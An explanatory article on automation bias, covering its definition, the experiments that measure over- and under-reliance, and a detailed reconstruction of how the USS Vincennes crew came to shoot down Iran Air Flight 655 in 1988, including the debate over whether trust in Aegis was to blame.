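# Automation bias and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

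## What automation bias is and how to recognise it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. It can affect people who use decision aids, which are systems that inform or recommend while a person decides. Examples include a cockpit computer that diagnoses engine faults, hospital software that checks prescriptions, and a warship's radar and identification equipment. The person is there partly to catch the system's errors, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so. Writers on the subject often illustrate it with Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, though they disagree about whether the case fits.

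The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation or reading, as when a driver follows the satnav's route past a road-closed sign. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when someone sends a letter addressed to "the manger" without rereading it because the spell-checker underlined nothing.

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A driver who no longer looks behind when reversing, because the car has parking sensors, is complacent on every trip, including those when nothing goes wrong. Overtrust is the attitude of trusting a system more than its reliability justifies. A householder who assumes that a carbon monoxide alarm will also detect a gas leak overtrusts it even before there is a leak. Algorithm aversion is the opposite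 failing, in which a person rejects automated advice that is better than the alternative. For example, a commuter might abandon a route planner after it leads into one traffic jam, although its routes are faster on average than the commuter's own.

The term "automation bias" comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s, when flight computers had begun to diagnose faults and recommend actions as well as fly the aircraft. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) had already examined how pilots in a simulator decided whether to shut down an engine. The term was in print by 1996, when *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) referred to a "possible" automation bias and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) used the term in its subtitle. The definition that later writers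 quote most comes from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. They defined automation bias as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental short cut. Because this definition includes a cause, anyone who attributes the same errors to misplaced trust cannot fully accept it. That is a reason to define the bias by the behaviour and leave its causes open.

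### The contrary-evidence condition

Following a machine into a mistake does not by itself show automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats contradicting evidence as part of the concept, using the example of two pilots who obey the same faulty navigation instruction. The first pilot's flight instruments visibly disagree with the instruction, while the second pilot has nothing to check it against. Only the first may be biased. Training in how to cross-check would not have helped the second, who was misinformed and needed a better instrument or a second source.

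Some definitions are looser. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the bias as over-reliance on an automated system, which can occur "even in the face of contradictory information". The word "even" implies that the bias can also occur without contradictory information. Under that definition, nearly any accident in which an operator trusted a faulty machine counts as automation bias, and the label no longer separates errors of judgement from equipment failures.

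Deciding when evidence counts as available is harder. A correct reading may exist somewhere in a system but be out of practical reach, several menus down or on a screen that nobody had a reason to check. Jovchevski and colleagues propose testing whether a person with the expertise the role requires, making their best mental effort, could have recognised that the information contradicted the machine. The evidence does not count as available if the design or the workload meant that reaching it would have taken unreasonable effort. An error made by an operator who had too much to do, or too little time to look, is therefore a different kind of failure from automation bias, even if the outward act is identical.

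Jovchevski and colleagues apply this reasoning to Lavender, software that the Israeli military used during the Gaza war to list potential targets. According to the accounts they cite, analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each approval. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify a target, they argue, the resulting killings were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. The argument therefore depends on whether the analysts could have taken longer than a few seconds.

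Time pressure does not always excuse a failure to check, however. Research reviews list workload and time constraints among the factors that strengthen or weaken automation bias, so the bias can occur under some pressure. The concept no longer applies when the pressure is so great that no competent person could have checked. An investigator has to judge where that point lay in each case, and careful investigators may disagree.

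### Weak and strong forms

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In weak automation bias, the operator follows the machine without consulting the evidence that contradicts it, like the driver at the closed road who never looks up from the satnav. In strong automation bias, the operator has seen the evidence but follows the machine anyway, like the driver who reads the sign and concludes that the satnav is more likely to be right.

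Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the weak form with a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In the simpler cases, incorrect advice from the software raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with a condition with no software. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information they could have used to check the advice. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that weak bias is close to complacency, and they regard it as a form of negligence in high-stakes work.

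Their example of the strong form is a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their independent assessment. The change improved accuracy in 29 of those cases. In the other 38, about 7 per cent of all assisted estimates, an expert abandoned a correct initial assessment for a wrong one. Inattention does not explain these errors, because the experts had examined the tissue themselves.

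It is debatable whether such cases count as bias. An expert who is unsure of an estimate, and who knows the system has done well before, may be reasonable to defer to it, and the experiment did not control for the experts' confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the person is. They give the example of a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant with an irregular income to be creditworthy, then defers to a scoring system that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that people with such incomes are under-represented in the system's data. This deference does look biased, but the reason is that the officer knows about the defect. Without that knowledge, a single bad outcome would be weak evidence of bias, because a sensible policy of deference will also fail sometimes.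 Rosbach's experts did worse overall by deferring, but only by 38 to 29.

A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024 is better evidence that the strong form exists. Players saw another player's past choices and judged for themselves whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 44 per cent still cooperated when encouraged to by advice labelled as coming from an AI, compared with 6 per cent of a control group. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

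The distinction matters in practice because a display that shows the operator the contrary reading can correct only the weak form. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA from the group that had studied the bias in cockpits, Skitka described written scenarios in which students saw a computer's recommendation beside a conflicting gauge and were told how reliable each was. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, which suggests that, in that setting at least, people used the evidence in front of them.

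### Counting both kinds of mistake

To measure how well someone uses advice, you need to know both whether they followed it and whether it was right. In an invented example, a clerk reviews 200 insurance claims with software that recommends paying or refusing each one, and auditors later establish the correct answers.

| | Clerk followed the advice | Clerk rejected the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
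| Advice right | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Advice wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The rate of wrongly followed advice is the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk accepted, 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The rate of wrongly rejected advice is the share of right recommendations that the clerk refused, 20 out of 160, or 12.5 per cent. Researchers usually call these over-reliance and under-reliance. The 10 wrongly accepted recommendations make up only 5 per cent of all 200 claims, and that figure would fall if the software improved, even if the clerk became no better at spotting its errors. The 7 per cent in the pathology study is also a share of all cases.

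Suppose that the company then warns the clerk about automation bias, and the software is exactly as accurate over the next 200 claims. The clerk now accepts only 5 of the 40 wrong recommendations but refuses 48 of the 160 right ones. The rate of wrongly followed advice has halved to 12.5 per cent, but the rate of wrongly rejected advice has risen to 30 per cent, and correct decisions have fallen from 170 to 147. A company that measured only the first rate would call the warning a success. A clerk who refused every recommendation would have a perfect score on that measure while getting 160 of the 200 claims wrong.

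The plain rate of agreement is no better a measure. The clerk in the table followed 75 per cent of the advice. A clerk who accepted three in every four recommendations without reading the claims would have the same rate, but would be right only 130 times.

Total accuracy can also mislead, as an experiment with real advice shows. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI system that was right on 75 per cent of the listings. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with explanations. Correct decisions rose from 61.8 per cent with the plainest display to 66.9 per cent with the fullest, but nothing in the results suggests that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. The share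 of correct advice they rejected fell from 32.2 to 22.6 per cent, while the share of wrong advice they followed rose from 56.2 to 64.6 per cent, although this rise was too small to rule out chance across the experiment's four displays. They scored higher because they followed more of the advice and most of it was right, but they would have scored 75 per cent by following all of it.

Few studies report everything that such an analysis needs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 13 reported over-reliance as a separate measure and 8 reported under-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also notes that past research often examined the two separately, though assessing appropriate reliance requires both. Over-reliance is not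 always the larger of the two. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to be helped, while the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases in which they had started out correct.

Many experimenters refine the table by recording the person's own answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes. A person who starts out right and receives wrong advice may keep their answer or switch to the wrong one, and a person who starts out wrong and receives right advice may correct their answer or keep it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) computes its over-reliance and under-reliance rates from cases like these, in which the first answer and the advice differ. The procedure separates people whom the advice misled from people who would have made the same mistake unaided. However, someone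 who must answer first has already looked at the evidence, so the experiment can detect strong automation bias but largely prevents the weak form. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this kind of sequence.

Following a wrong recommendation counts as automation bias only if the person had evidence against it. Buyers in the used-car experiment had the photographs, specifications and price, but three automotive experts had set the correct answers, and an amateur may not have been able to tell that the AI was wrong. The rate at which buyers followed wrong advice is therefore an upper limit on the rate of automation bias.

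### What accidents, experiments and field observation can establish

Accident investigators can often reconstruct what each display showed and what each person did, and so decide whether contrary evidence was within reach. They cannot work out how often people wrongly follow automated advice, because the disasters they study come from cases where the advice was wrong and somebody followed it. No one investigates the days when the same crew rejected a bad reading or rightly accepted a good one. Investigators also have no comparison crew that faced the same events without the machine.

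Experiments can supply that comparison. In one of Skitka's studies, students monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aided students knew that the aid could err and that the gauges could not. They responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 in 100 against 84, but they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.2. Because both groups faced the same six events, the difference can be attributed to the aid. Commission errors have no equivalent control, since people without an aid have no wrong instruction to follow. The participants were also undergraduates, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied on lay people or paid online workers. Such experiments do not establish how often trained operators make the same errors when lives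 are at stake and the machine may go months without a fault.

Observing systems in use comes closer to those conditions but gives researchers less control. They can count how often operators accept a machine's output and measure how long they look at it first, but often have no independent record of which outputs were right, so they cannot calculate the two rates. Operators can also accept an output for reasons unrelated to trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software that predicts reoffending particularly reliable. They still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

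## How the USS Vincennes came to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast, on its way to Dubai. Everyone on board died. The ship's captain, William Rogers, believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack.

The main source for what happened is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation and signed his findings on 28 July. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each added an endorsement with his own opinions. Fogarty's team had the magnetic tapes on which the ship's computers recorded radar tracks, replies from aircraft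 transponders and most of the operators' button presses. The crew's testimony to the team often contradicted the tapes. The Pentagon blanked out many passages in the version it released in 1988, and a fuller text became public later. Fogarty gave times in Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres).

### The gun battle

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The United States began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. That May an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and US commanders then revised their rules of engagement to make clear that a captain did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 18 April 1988, after an Iranian mine damaged another frigate, US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar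 Abbas in response, and a US cruiser hit one that ignored its warnings.

Bandar Abbas served both airliners and military aircraft. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 there, and US intelligence staff warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. The F-14 was built mainly to fight other aircraft. Fogarty listed the ability of Iran's F-14s to attack ships among the reasons for Rogers's decision, but Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, describes it in *The Fog of War* as a possibility with no actual intelligence to support it.

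At 03:30 on 3 July the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and soon counted 13. According to Fogarty, the commander of the destroyer squadron sent the Vincennes north at 04:12 to investigate. Cox writes that Rogers took the ship 50 miles from its assigned station and that the squadron commander countermanded the move. In both accounts the Vincennes's helicopter stayed near the boats, and at 06:15 its crew reported that one had fired at them. They had seen flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away. Cox describes ten rounds of machine-gun fire ahead of the helicopter, probably meant as a warning.

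Rogers headed for the boats at high speed. At 06:39 he asked Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the US task force from a ship in Bahrain, for permission to open fire. Less asked him to make sure the boats were not leaving, and the Vincennes crew replied that the boats were coming closer. The Vincennes and the Montgomery opened fire at 06:43 and were still fighting when the airliner took off.

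Fogarty found that the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during this fight. The Pentagon removed that finding from the 1988 release. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, but according to Cox, he later acknowledged that this was wrong. Cox also says that Less did not know where the ship was when he gave permission to fire.

### What Aegis did and did not do

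Aegis is the US Navy's shipboard system of radar, computers, displays and missiles for air defence. It can follow many aircraft at once, and it gives each one a track number, calculates its position, course, speed and altitude, and shares this information with other ships over a radio data link. The crew of the Vincennes operated it from the combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles.

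Four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed the tactical picture to the captain and his senior officers. Each aircraft appeared as a symbol with a line for its course and speed, and an operator could attach a short typed label. The screens could not display altitude as it changed. To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select, or "hook", the aircraft and read the figure from a small text display on the console. Rogers did not usually consult his own text display and relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to read it. During the gun battle he kept his large screen on the Iranian boats.

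Aegis also handled identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which an aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Military aircraft can reply in several modes, including Mode II, which only they use, and Mode III, which civilian aircraft also use. Once a minute, the main computer queried the aircraft it was tracking and attached each reply to the right track. Some operators could also query a chosen area themselves using a separate box, the remote control indicator. It displayed every reply it received, whether or not the computer had matched the reply to an aircraft.

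None of this equipment could distinguish an airliner from a fighter. The ship's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size, and Crowe wrote in his endorsement that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as "capable of identifying the type of aircraft being tracked", which was still a matter for human judgement. One automatic rule labelled aircraft as assumed enemies, but only at speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and the airliner never reached 400. An operator, not the computer, first classified Flight 655 as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, following a task-force instruction to classify every aircraft from Iran that way. Crist said afterwards that he would have the instruction corrected.

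The crew, not Aegis, made the decision to fire. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a missile-guidance radar, but nothing happened because the officer who had to authorise it had not finished the procedure. The system kept prompting that officer to select a weapon, but he kept pressing the wrong buttons. He found the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key.

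### Seven minutes

Rogers had rearranged his crew for the Gulf. He placed his most trusted air-defence officer at his left to advise him on aircraft, and this adviser also had to report by radio to Less. The ship's own anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have directed the operators tracking aircraft, had not completed his qualification for the post. The two petty officers who matter most in what followed were the identification supervisor, who worked out what each aircraft was, and the tactical information coordinator, who kept the senior officers informed about it. They spoke over an internal voice circuit meant for a few senior positions. So many others had plugged into it that the sound deteriorated, and the crew had to switch back and forth between two channels.

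Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late. Controllers had cleared it to climb to 14,000 feet along Amber 59, an airway 20 miles wide. Before takeoff, the crew had set the transponder to Mode III code 6760, as the control tower instructed. The tower did not warn them about the gun battle. The Vincennes detected the aircraft at once, 47 miles away and at 900 feet.

The Vincennes sent its first warning at 06:49, on the military distress frequency. A briefing for ships new to the Gulf had advised that airliners would not answer on that frequency. The ship sent its first warning on the civilian distress frequency at 06:50. In all, it sent five warnings on the military frequency and three on the civilian one. They gave details such as course, speed and altitude, but none included the airliner's transponder code, which would have shown the pilot which aircraft the ship meant.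 Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply and a possible F-14. Within about a minute, the tactical information coordinator had passed the label to other ships, an operator had typed it beside the symbol on the large screen, and Rogers's adviser had told Less that an F-14 was approaching. During that minute, one of the ship's two main guns jammed with a shell in the barrel. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles.

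At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the adviser told Less that the Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned back. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification. Around this time another officer, who had watched the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that it might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

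The aircraft reached 20 miles at 06:52, and Rogers held his fire. His ship had detected none of the electronic emissions that might have confirmed that the aircraft was a fighter. He ordered the crew to illuminate it with a missile-guidance radar, but because the authorisation was unfinished, the system did not assign one until after he had turned the firing key. At 06:53 the frigate USS Sides, whose captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, sent a final warning on the civilian frequency. It was the only warning that quoted the aircraft's transponder code.

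Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* puts the aircraft 11 miles from the ship then. He believed his missiles would become less effective inside ten miles, and Iran had air-to-surface missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. The ship launched two missiles, at 06:54:22 and 06:54:23. They hit the airliner at 06:54:43, when it was eight miles away at 13,500 feet.

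Crist counted seven minutes and five seconds between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. The airliner was still inside its airway, 3.35 miles west of the centre line. At 07:19 the Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. In its later case at the International Court of Justice, Iran stated that 290 passengers and crew had died and that the aircraft had been in Iranian airspace.

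### The Mode II reading

The military code came from the identification supervisor's separate IFF box. To use it, he had to select an aircraft and set a range gate, which limited the box to replies from around a chosen distance. As the airliner took off, he selected it and placed the gate over Bandar Abbas. He left the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved out over the sea on his display, but the gate stayed over Bandar Abbas because he had to move it by hand and did not.

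In 90 seconds at the recorded speeds, the airliner flew about six miles. By then the box was accepting replies from the area of the airfield instead of from the aircraft on the operator's display. When it displayed Mode II code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, the operator took this to be the airliner's reply.

The U.S. Department of Defense investigation concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. Navy specialists found that the weather that morning favoured ducting, in which layers of air above the sea carry radio signals much further than usual, so a reply from the airfield could have reached the ship. Nobody established which aircraft sent it. Fogarty named an F-14, an F-4 and a C-130 transport as candidates, and Cox considers an F-14 the most likely. Crist called the explanation plausible but impossible to verify.

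Fogarty also mentioned a simpler possibility, that someone misread a C-130's Mode I code 11 as Mode II code 1100. But the C-130 left Bandar Abbas as the missiles were launched, four minutes after the supervisor's announcement. The misreading fits better with the testimony of another operator, who remembered noting a Mode II code shortly before the missiles hit.

From take-off until the missiles struck, the main computer held only Mode III code 6760, the correct civilian code, for Flight 655. It never attached a Mode II reply to the aircraft. The tactical information coordinator testified that he queried the aircraft again after hearing the announcement and got only a Mode III reply, but continued to treat it as an F-14. According to Cox, the anti-air warfare coordinator accepted the Mode II and Mode III readings together because Iranian military aircraft sometimes transmitted in both modes.

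Some of the crew may already have had an F-14 in mind. Several remembered an earlier report of F-14s from the ship's signals-intelligence room, although the man on duty there denied making one. Fogarty thought he probably had made one. Crist considered the supervisor's announcement decisive either way, because it put the F-14 label into the system.

Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft automatically. The 1988 public release described the error but left out this recommendation.

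### The missed timetable entry

On 28 June the task force had sent its ships a list of airline flights for the first time. The list included Flight 655, which was due to leave Bandar Abbas at 09:50 Iranian time (06:20 GMT) on Sundays and Tuesdays, and 3 July was a Sunday.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, the identification supervisor checked the flight schedule when the aircraft first appeared but did not find Flight 655. The investigation does not explain why he missed it. According to Cox, the anti-air warfare coordinator asked a sailor to check, and the sailor answered that no such flight was listed. Cox attributes the mistake partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

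Airline timetables were of limited use in the Gulf. Eighteen commercial airways crossed it and covered at least half its navigable area, and Oman's control centre handled at least 1,775 airline flights in the week ending 13 July. Fogarty concluded that US ships had too little current information about airline schedules, routes and transponder codes, and that a single ship would struggle to keep it up to date. US crews were also more used to challenging military aircraft than airliners. By Fogarty's figures, US ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the shooting, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were airliners.

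The large screen in front of Rogers's adviser showed the airway, Amber 59, as a single line slightly west of its true centre, instead of a band 20 miles wide. Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centre of their routes, so he thought it unusual for an aircraft to be three or four miles to one side.

### The reports of descent

The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, when the airliner was 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that the aircraft was descending. He had been calling out updates whenever the circuit was free because, he testified, he feared the gun battle would make the senior officers forget about the aircraft. By the end he was shouting. The investigation concluded that roughly 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

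The coordinator's own text display and the one in front of Rogers's adviser would both have shown the altitude rising, but the adviser did not check his. He explained that he had worked with these men and considered them reliable. According to Crist, the adviser told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending rapidly towards the ship. Three other crew members also remembered a descent, but Crowe questioned whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

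The data tapes show that the airliner did not descend before the missiles hit. They do not show exactly what the coordinator said, because the ship did not record the internal circuit. The coordinator's reports are known only from testimony, which investigators began collecting three days after the shooting. By then the Vincennes had sent its superiors a written account that put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, and several witnesses gave the same figure. The airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor had remembered this altitude and assigned it to the wrong moment.

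Fogarty could not fully explain the coordinator's reports. He suggested that the coordinator had called out only the range, which was falling, and that listeners had mistaken the numbers for altitudes. Alternatively, the coordinator might have confused range and altitude on his display. Navy medical specialists proposed scenario fulfilment, meaning that the coordinator saw the data as fitting the situation he already expected.

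### What the system recorded and what the captain heard

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported to Rogers |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Steady climb: 900 feet on detection, 11,000 feet at 15 miles, 12,950 feet at 10 miles, about 13,500 feet at impact | Correct until about 15 miles, then descending |
| Speed | 371 knots at 16 miles, 385 knots at 10 miles | Increasing |
| Transponder | Mode III code 6760 only | Mode II code 1100, associated with Iranian F-14s |
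| Aircraft type | Not something the system could determine | F-14, with one suggestion that it might be an airliner |
| Flight path | Inside the airway, on a course of between 202 and 211 degrees | Had left its route and was moving into an attack position |
| Reply to warnings | None | None |
| Electronic emissions | None detected | None detected |

The reports of increasing speed were partly true. The airliner accelerated as it climbed, from 232 knots at 06:48 to 371 knots at 06:53, but then its speed barely changed. The ship's written account gave 445 knots, about 60 knots above the highest speed on the tapes.

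Rogers also testified that the aircraft was closing on a constant bearing, which would mean a collision course. The bearing from the ship was constant at first, at 025 degrees when the aircraft was 47 miles away and again at 34 miles. By 16 miles it had shifted to 018 degrees, and it was 010 degrees when the ship fired its first missile. On that course the airliner would have passed a few miles west of the Vincennes.

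Crowe's first public statement largely repeated the crew's version. He said that the aircraft was outside its normal corridor, diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and giving electronic indications of an F-14. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

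### Track numbers 4474 and 4131

Cox gives another explanation for the report of a descent, based on a change of track number. The Vincennes first shared the airliner's position with other ships under the number 4474. The Sides had also detected the aircraft and was sharing it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and withdrew 4474. According to Cox, the computer then reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Rogers, unaware of the change, asked what 4474 was doing. Someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

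Much of this is in the full text of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation. According to its timeline, the Vincennes adopted 4131 at 06:48. At 06:51 the British warship HMS Manchester joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. Another ship therefore reused the number, which differs slightly from Cox's version. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. The system was then tracking that aircraft 110 miles away, at an altitude of 11,900 feet and a speed of 448 knots. That speed is very close to the 445 knots in the ship's written account, a speed the airliner never reached.

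One operator's testimony also fits. The operator remembered the airliner peaking at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and then starting to descend, but its recorded altitude at that distance was 8,400 feet. Anyone who read the jet's altitude and soon afterwards the airliner's would have seen a similar apparent drop. However, according to the timeline, a different operator selected 4474, so the match may be a coincidence.

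Fogarty's 1988 investigation records no question from Rogers about 4474 and no answer to one, though that exchange is central to Cox's account. Its single altitude reading for the jet does not show whether the jet was descending. The missing record is weak evidence against the exchange, since the ship did not record the internal circuit and the tapes did not preserve what Rogers selected on his display. The timing is a stronger objection. The number 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, by about 06:53:45 at the latest, which is roughly when Rogers first received wrong altitude reports. A mix-up in the previous minute could have suggested a descent, but the later reports could not have come from the jet's data.

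Fogarty stated that no track "crossover" had occurred, meaning that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 on the data link. Someone could still have asked about the airliner by its old number, 4474, a possibility he did not discuss. Readers of the 1988 release had little chance of noticing this because the Pentagon had blanked out the entry about HMS Manchester but left in the one about the operator. As a result, 4474 reappeared 110 miles away without explanation.

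The argument appears to have begun with Rogers, who published a memoir, *Storm Center*, in 1992. The Black Vault's *The Shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655*, a page on an archive of government documents, reproduces the abstract of a master's thesis by Kristen Dotterway, a US Air Force captain. She reported that her quantitative analysis supported "Captain Rogers' argument", which included a track-number problem and the presence of another aircraft. Roberts and Dotterway (1995) brought the case to an academic journal in *The vincennes incident*, with a subtitle about whether there had been "another player on the stage". Cox lists only two sources, Fogarty's investigation and a 2012 history by David Crist, a historian for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Cox presumably took the exchange about 4474 from Crist's book, since it is not in Fogarty's findings.

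## Was the Vincennes disaster caused by trust in the machine?

On 11 July 1988, two days before Fogarty's formal hearings began, the Washington Post reported that computer errors might have caused the shooting. Senior military officials who had been briefed on it told the paper that the ship's computers wrongly identified the aircraft as hostile and recommended the wrong response to Rogers, who believed them. The Post wrote that the people on the airliner "may have been the first known victims of 'artificial intelligence'". The AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers, reprinted the opening of the report.

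Later writers have blamed the crew's state of mind, their failure to heed the computer, or the design of the displays and the organisation around them. Some writers had a stake in the answer. *The Hard Realities of War*, an August 1988 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, dismissed most of the early verdicts as extensions of the analysts' "pet theories".

### Deference to the computer

The best argument for blaming deference, which does not depend on the details of Aegis, appeared in the Los Angeles Times on 18 July 1988, in Peter Zimmerman's essay *Man in Loop Can Only Be as Flawless as Computers*. Zimmerman was a physicist who directed a project on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. Congress had required that a human make the final decision in any such system. Using the Vincennes as his example, Zimmerman replied that this "man in the loop"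 would have no information except what the sensors and computers gave him, so he could not second-guess them and his approval would be a formality.

Rogers did depend on his equipment in this way, and he told investigators that nobody could have identified the aircraft by sight. But Zimmerman also wrote that the ship's computers had decided that the Airbus was probably hostile and that the captain "simply accepted the machine's judgment". Aegis made no such judgement, because it could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Some readers of the AIList Digest suspected this within days. Ted Jardine, writing from a Boeing address, called the idea that Aegis contained AI "patently ridiculous". Bill O'Farrell of Syracuse University wondered whether the system merely matched signals to words, in which case the dead might be victims of "table look-up". Jardine and O'Farrell were also guessing,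 and O'Farrell asked whether anyone knew how Aegis worked.

The label "F-14" appeared on one of the ship's large screens because an operator had typed it in. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation, General Crist wrote that entering the label into the system produced "a positive, authoritative identification". The screen showed a petty officer's inference beside the course and speed measured by radar, and some of the crew may have thought the computer had identified the plane. However, the testimony suggests that the identification spread mainly by voice. Many of the crew remembered hearing "F-14" over the internal circuits or across the room, and Rogers kept his own screen on the gunboats.

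The computer held evidence that the aircraft was not attacking, so Zimmerman's claim that the human had no information with which to challenge the computer is also wrong. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged" the airliner. Rogers would have done better to trust the machine more, which is close to the opposite of the Post's story.

The newspapers changed their explanation within a month. On 5 August the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reported that investigators blamed jitters brought on by the gun battle, and asked whether the Navy trained its sailors well enough for such complex equipment. The earlier explanation survived in two other accounts, which attributed the crew's errors to the equipment. Chiu (1990), in *The Instructive Tragedy of the Airbus*, wrote that the "most sophisticated technology" had mistaken the airliner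 for an F-14. The magazine Sojourners wrote that electronic technology had informed Rogers that the plane was hostile and descending.

### Expectation and trusted colleagues

Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories differed so much from the data tapes. They reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and they attributed the differences to scenario fulfilment. Under stress, they wrote, "the mind may reject incongruent data". The tactical information coordinator, who called out the false descent, had many reasons to expect an attack. Besides the intelligence warnings and the gun battle, an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft to the west had turned towards the ship, as it might to find targets for a fighter. After the Mode II announcement he had no doubt that the approaching aircraft was an F-14, and he might have expected an attacking F-14 to dive.

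Unlike the others, this explanation accounts for the crew's inconsistent treatment of their equipment. They accepted a single identification reading that suggested a fighter but disregarded a series of altitude readings that did not suggest an attack. A general tendency to trust or distrust computers should have led them to treat both kinds of reading the same way, whereas a crew expecting an F-14 would accept the identification and overlook the altitudes.

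Expectation alone does not explain the timing of the errors. The coordinator had accepted the F-14 label by about 06:50, but the altitudes that reached Rogers stayed correct for almost four more minutes, until 06:53:45, when a run of false reports suddenly began. Rising stress might explain the change, and so might confusion of range with altitude, which Fogarty also considered possible. Scenario fulfilment is also difficult to refute, because it would fit almost any mistake consistent with the crew's fears.

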